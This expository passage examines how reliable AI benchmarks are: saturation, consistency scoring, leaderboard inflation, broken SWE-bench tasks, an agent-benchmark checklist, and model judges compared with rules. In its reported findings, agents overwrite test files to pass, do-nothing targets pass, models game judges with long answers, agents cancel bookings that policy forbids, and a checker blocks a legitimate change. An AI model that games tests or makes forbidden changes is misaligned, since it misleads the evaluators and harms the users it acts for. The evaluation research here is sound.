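A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can't reliably tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

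S is close to 1 when the gap between the two scores is small compared with its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results.

That choice strongly affects S. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth best 87%. S is 0.92 (very high saturation) with m = 20, but 0.17 (low) with the full 400 questions. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from m = 20 to the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, 82% moved to a different one of their five saturation bands, usually a neighbouring one. The count of 29 is therefore rough, though the ranking stayed similar.

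Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and expert-written ones resisted saturation better. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but this finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

An adaptive tester can remove the ceiling on benchmark scores by writing harder tests, but only up to the difficulty at which it can still write and mark them correctly. Tests can also become too hard to distinguish between the systems being tested. This happened when Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as an auditor and the safe models' scores nearly converged.

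### A fixed test of consistency

Changing what counts as success can also make a saturated test informative again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times.

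If a model answers a prompt correctly c times out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen attempts are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. The result is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the results for a family's four prompts gives the family score, which is the chance of getting 16 out of 16 right. One mistake in a family's 24 answers lowers the family score from 100% to 33%, although single-try accuracy is 96%.

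| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at the same prompt, all correct | Four attempts at each of four variants, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% on the family score. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from under 7 points to 29.

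The family score combines consistent failures with errors that come and go. GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly varied between attempts at the same prompt, and most of its drop came from having to get four variants right. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six attempts. A developer would look for a different cause for these consistent failures than for the intermittent ones.

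The 86% figure doesn't describe everyday use either, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of their trial models had failed. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent. People working without tools answered 91% of the original prompts correctly, but they did not repeat those prompts or try the variants.

A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers against a key. Another model reviewed the answers marked wrong and found that about 3% might be right. It did not review the answers marked correct, so it couldn't detect lenient grading.

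An evaluator agent could measure consistency the same way, but it would have to repeat a set of prompts instead of exploring, which would make the evaluation a fixed test.

### Tuning to known items

Developers can overfit a system to a benchmark without training on its items. If they test every change on the same public tasks and keep whatever raises the score, some of the changes will help only on those tasks.

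Choosing the best of many results also inflates a score. If a company tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points above the true level on average. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, cites an audit of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard that found companies testing dozens of private versions and publishing the best.

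*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the inflation with a private set of similar difficulty:

inflation gap = score on the public set − score on the matched private set

A 2024 experiment built a private version of a question-answering benchmark and compared 20 models on it. The largest gap between a model's public and private scores was 16 points. *NitiBench+* cites a similar experiment with school arithmetic, in which several model families did up to 13% worse on the private version. Tuning to the public benchmark and leakage of its questions both raise only the public score, so these gaps can't be used to tell them apart.

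More recent evidence comes from MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026), which makes small changes to familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that strong scores dropped sharply when the requirements or the starting code changed slightly.

New tests make it harder to tune a system to particular questions, but developers can still tune it to the evaluator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "judge gaming" and gives the example of a model that learns to write long answers because its judge rates them higher. A developer who uses the same auditor every day could also fit a model to the scenarios that auditor uses most often. Reserving a second judge or auditor for the final evaluation would serve the same purpose as a private question set.

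### Tasks that reject correct work

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tasks as well as leakage. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these. In one task, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests also checked fixes for two others.

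About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so these tasks could account for most of the remaining 19%.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which turned out to have similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents read the code, ran the tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

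The best model nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete work. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

Lenient tests were a problem on SWE-bench Verified too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review code that had passed the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes.

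Evaluator agents can thus help repair a fixed benchmark, but they also make this kind of mistake when they write tests, as ProbeAgent did. An agent can also relax an overly strict test. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has fixed tasks, but a validation agent writes tests to suit each submission. This should reject fewer correct solutions, though Fu and colleagues found that rewriting tests to fit each target made the targets harder to tell apart.

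### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned problems like these into a checklist with three parts:

- Task validity: a target can complete the task only if it has the ability in question. The checks include clearing old data between tasks, keeping the answers out of the target's reach and proving that each task has a solution.
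- Outcome validity: the scoring rule passes a result only if the target completed the task. For example, a rule that searches for a phrase in the answer should notice the word "not".
- Reporting: the benchmark's makers publish its known weaknesses, their likely effect on scores, and the statistical uncertainty.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity and all ten with reporting. The table shows the most important distortions and one from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that the team repaired as a case study.

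| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Some requests are impossible to grant, and a target that does nothing passes them | A do-nothing target scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, software jobs | The target can overwrite the test files | A target can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
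| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | The script looks for a "sleep" command in a log without checking that it ran | Scores 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena, website tasks | The rules ignore irrelevant text, and a model judge accepts some empty answers | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Score of one leading agent 28 points too low |

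The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what a target could score by exploiting the fault, not how far published scores were wrong. Still, a target that did nothing on τ-bench scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which got 35%. A simple test with such a target would have exposed the problem.

### Rules and model judges on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) measured the errors of 12 model judges and five benchmarks' own scoring rules against the same human verdicts. The verdicts came from experts who reviewed 1,302 trajectories of web agents on those benchmarks.

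The rules were strict. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the rules' passes, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the trajectories that the experts considered successful. One rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave this answer. The judges were more lenient. The best one passed 83.1% of the successful trajectories, but 30% of the trajectories it passed were failures. In one of these, the user had asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent only put it in the cart.

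The table shows the resulting success rates on WebArena.

| Web agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The rules put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. Lù and colleagues present this as a weakness of fixed rules, but the model judge also put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, and its lead was only two or three tasks in both cases. More importantly, a strict rule lowers some models' scores more than others. It took 24 points off Claude's score and only 4 off Qwen2.5-VL's.

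None of the 12 judges could open a page or gather further evidence. An agent judge could have checked whether the shop had received an order for the cereal. AJ-Bench suggests that such checks mainly help a judge recognise good work and do less to stop it from passing bad work.

### Where an action takes effect

Web agents mostly look for information or fill in forms. A customer-service agent can also change records that a company's policy protects. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied such agents in 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one, a customer asks to cancel a booking that can't be canceled under the policy, and the agent cancels it anyway.

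Im compared three main methods. The benchmark's own rule compares the final database and the agent's actions with the expected ones. A model judge reads the conversation and the log of tool calls. The third method, a boundary check, examines only the point where an action takes effect. It tests whether the task required a change to the database and whether one occurred.

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's rule in only 56.2%. It passed 92% of the conversations that the rule failed. To see which was right, two people labelled 120 conversations. The table compares each method with the human labels. The model judges read complete transcripts.

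| Method | Agreement on whether the agent handled the task correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's rule | 82% | 0 | 9 |
| Boundary check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 58% | 0 | 40 |

The benchmark's rule did best overall, though it failed nine sound conversations. The boundary check was bound to catch every forbidden change because it uses the benchmark's notes, and Im counted a change as forbidden only if those notes did not call for one and the human labels also faulted the decision. Of the 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data, the check caught 24, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's rule caught 40. Most of the check's misses were expected changes with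 the wrong content or timing.

The log showed the forbidden action, so missing evidence doesn't explain the judges' mistakes here. When given the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures. An agent judge could query the database, but it would still have to interpret the policy. Even the two human labellers initially agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of cases. They were Im and a colleague, so labels from independent people would be a stronger reference.

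Im also placed a model in front of the database to check each change before it took effect. Without this check, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and adding it did not significantly reduce the rate. In one case, the checking model repeatedly blocked a legitimate change because it saw only the first 800 characters of each tool result, and the order's status appeared after that point.

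### What fixed tests keep

The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were possible because every target had attempted the same tasks. Once reviewers find a broken task, anyone with the saved results can remove it and recalculate every score. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants leaderboards to publish a second score on any cleaner subset, along with audit results, leakage checks and the hidden requirements in the tests. With an adaptive tester, a faulty question may affect only one target, and removing it leaves the targets with different tests.

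Fixed tests also take less compute to repeat, because the same prompt and script can run repeatedly without a planning model. Im's boundary check can grade saved conversations without calling any model.

Scores on the same items can also show progress over time. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although leakage and broken tasks make it hard to tell how much of the rise reflects better programming. Comparisons over time also depend on the environment staying the same, as OSWorld's broken website tasks show. *NitiBench+* keeps a 500-question test set private and holds another 672 questions in reserve to replace it if it leaks. Running a few models on both sets would show whether the new scores are comparable with the old ones.
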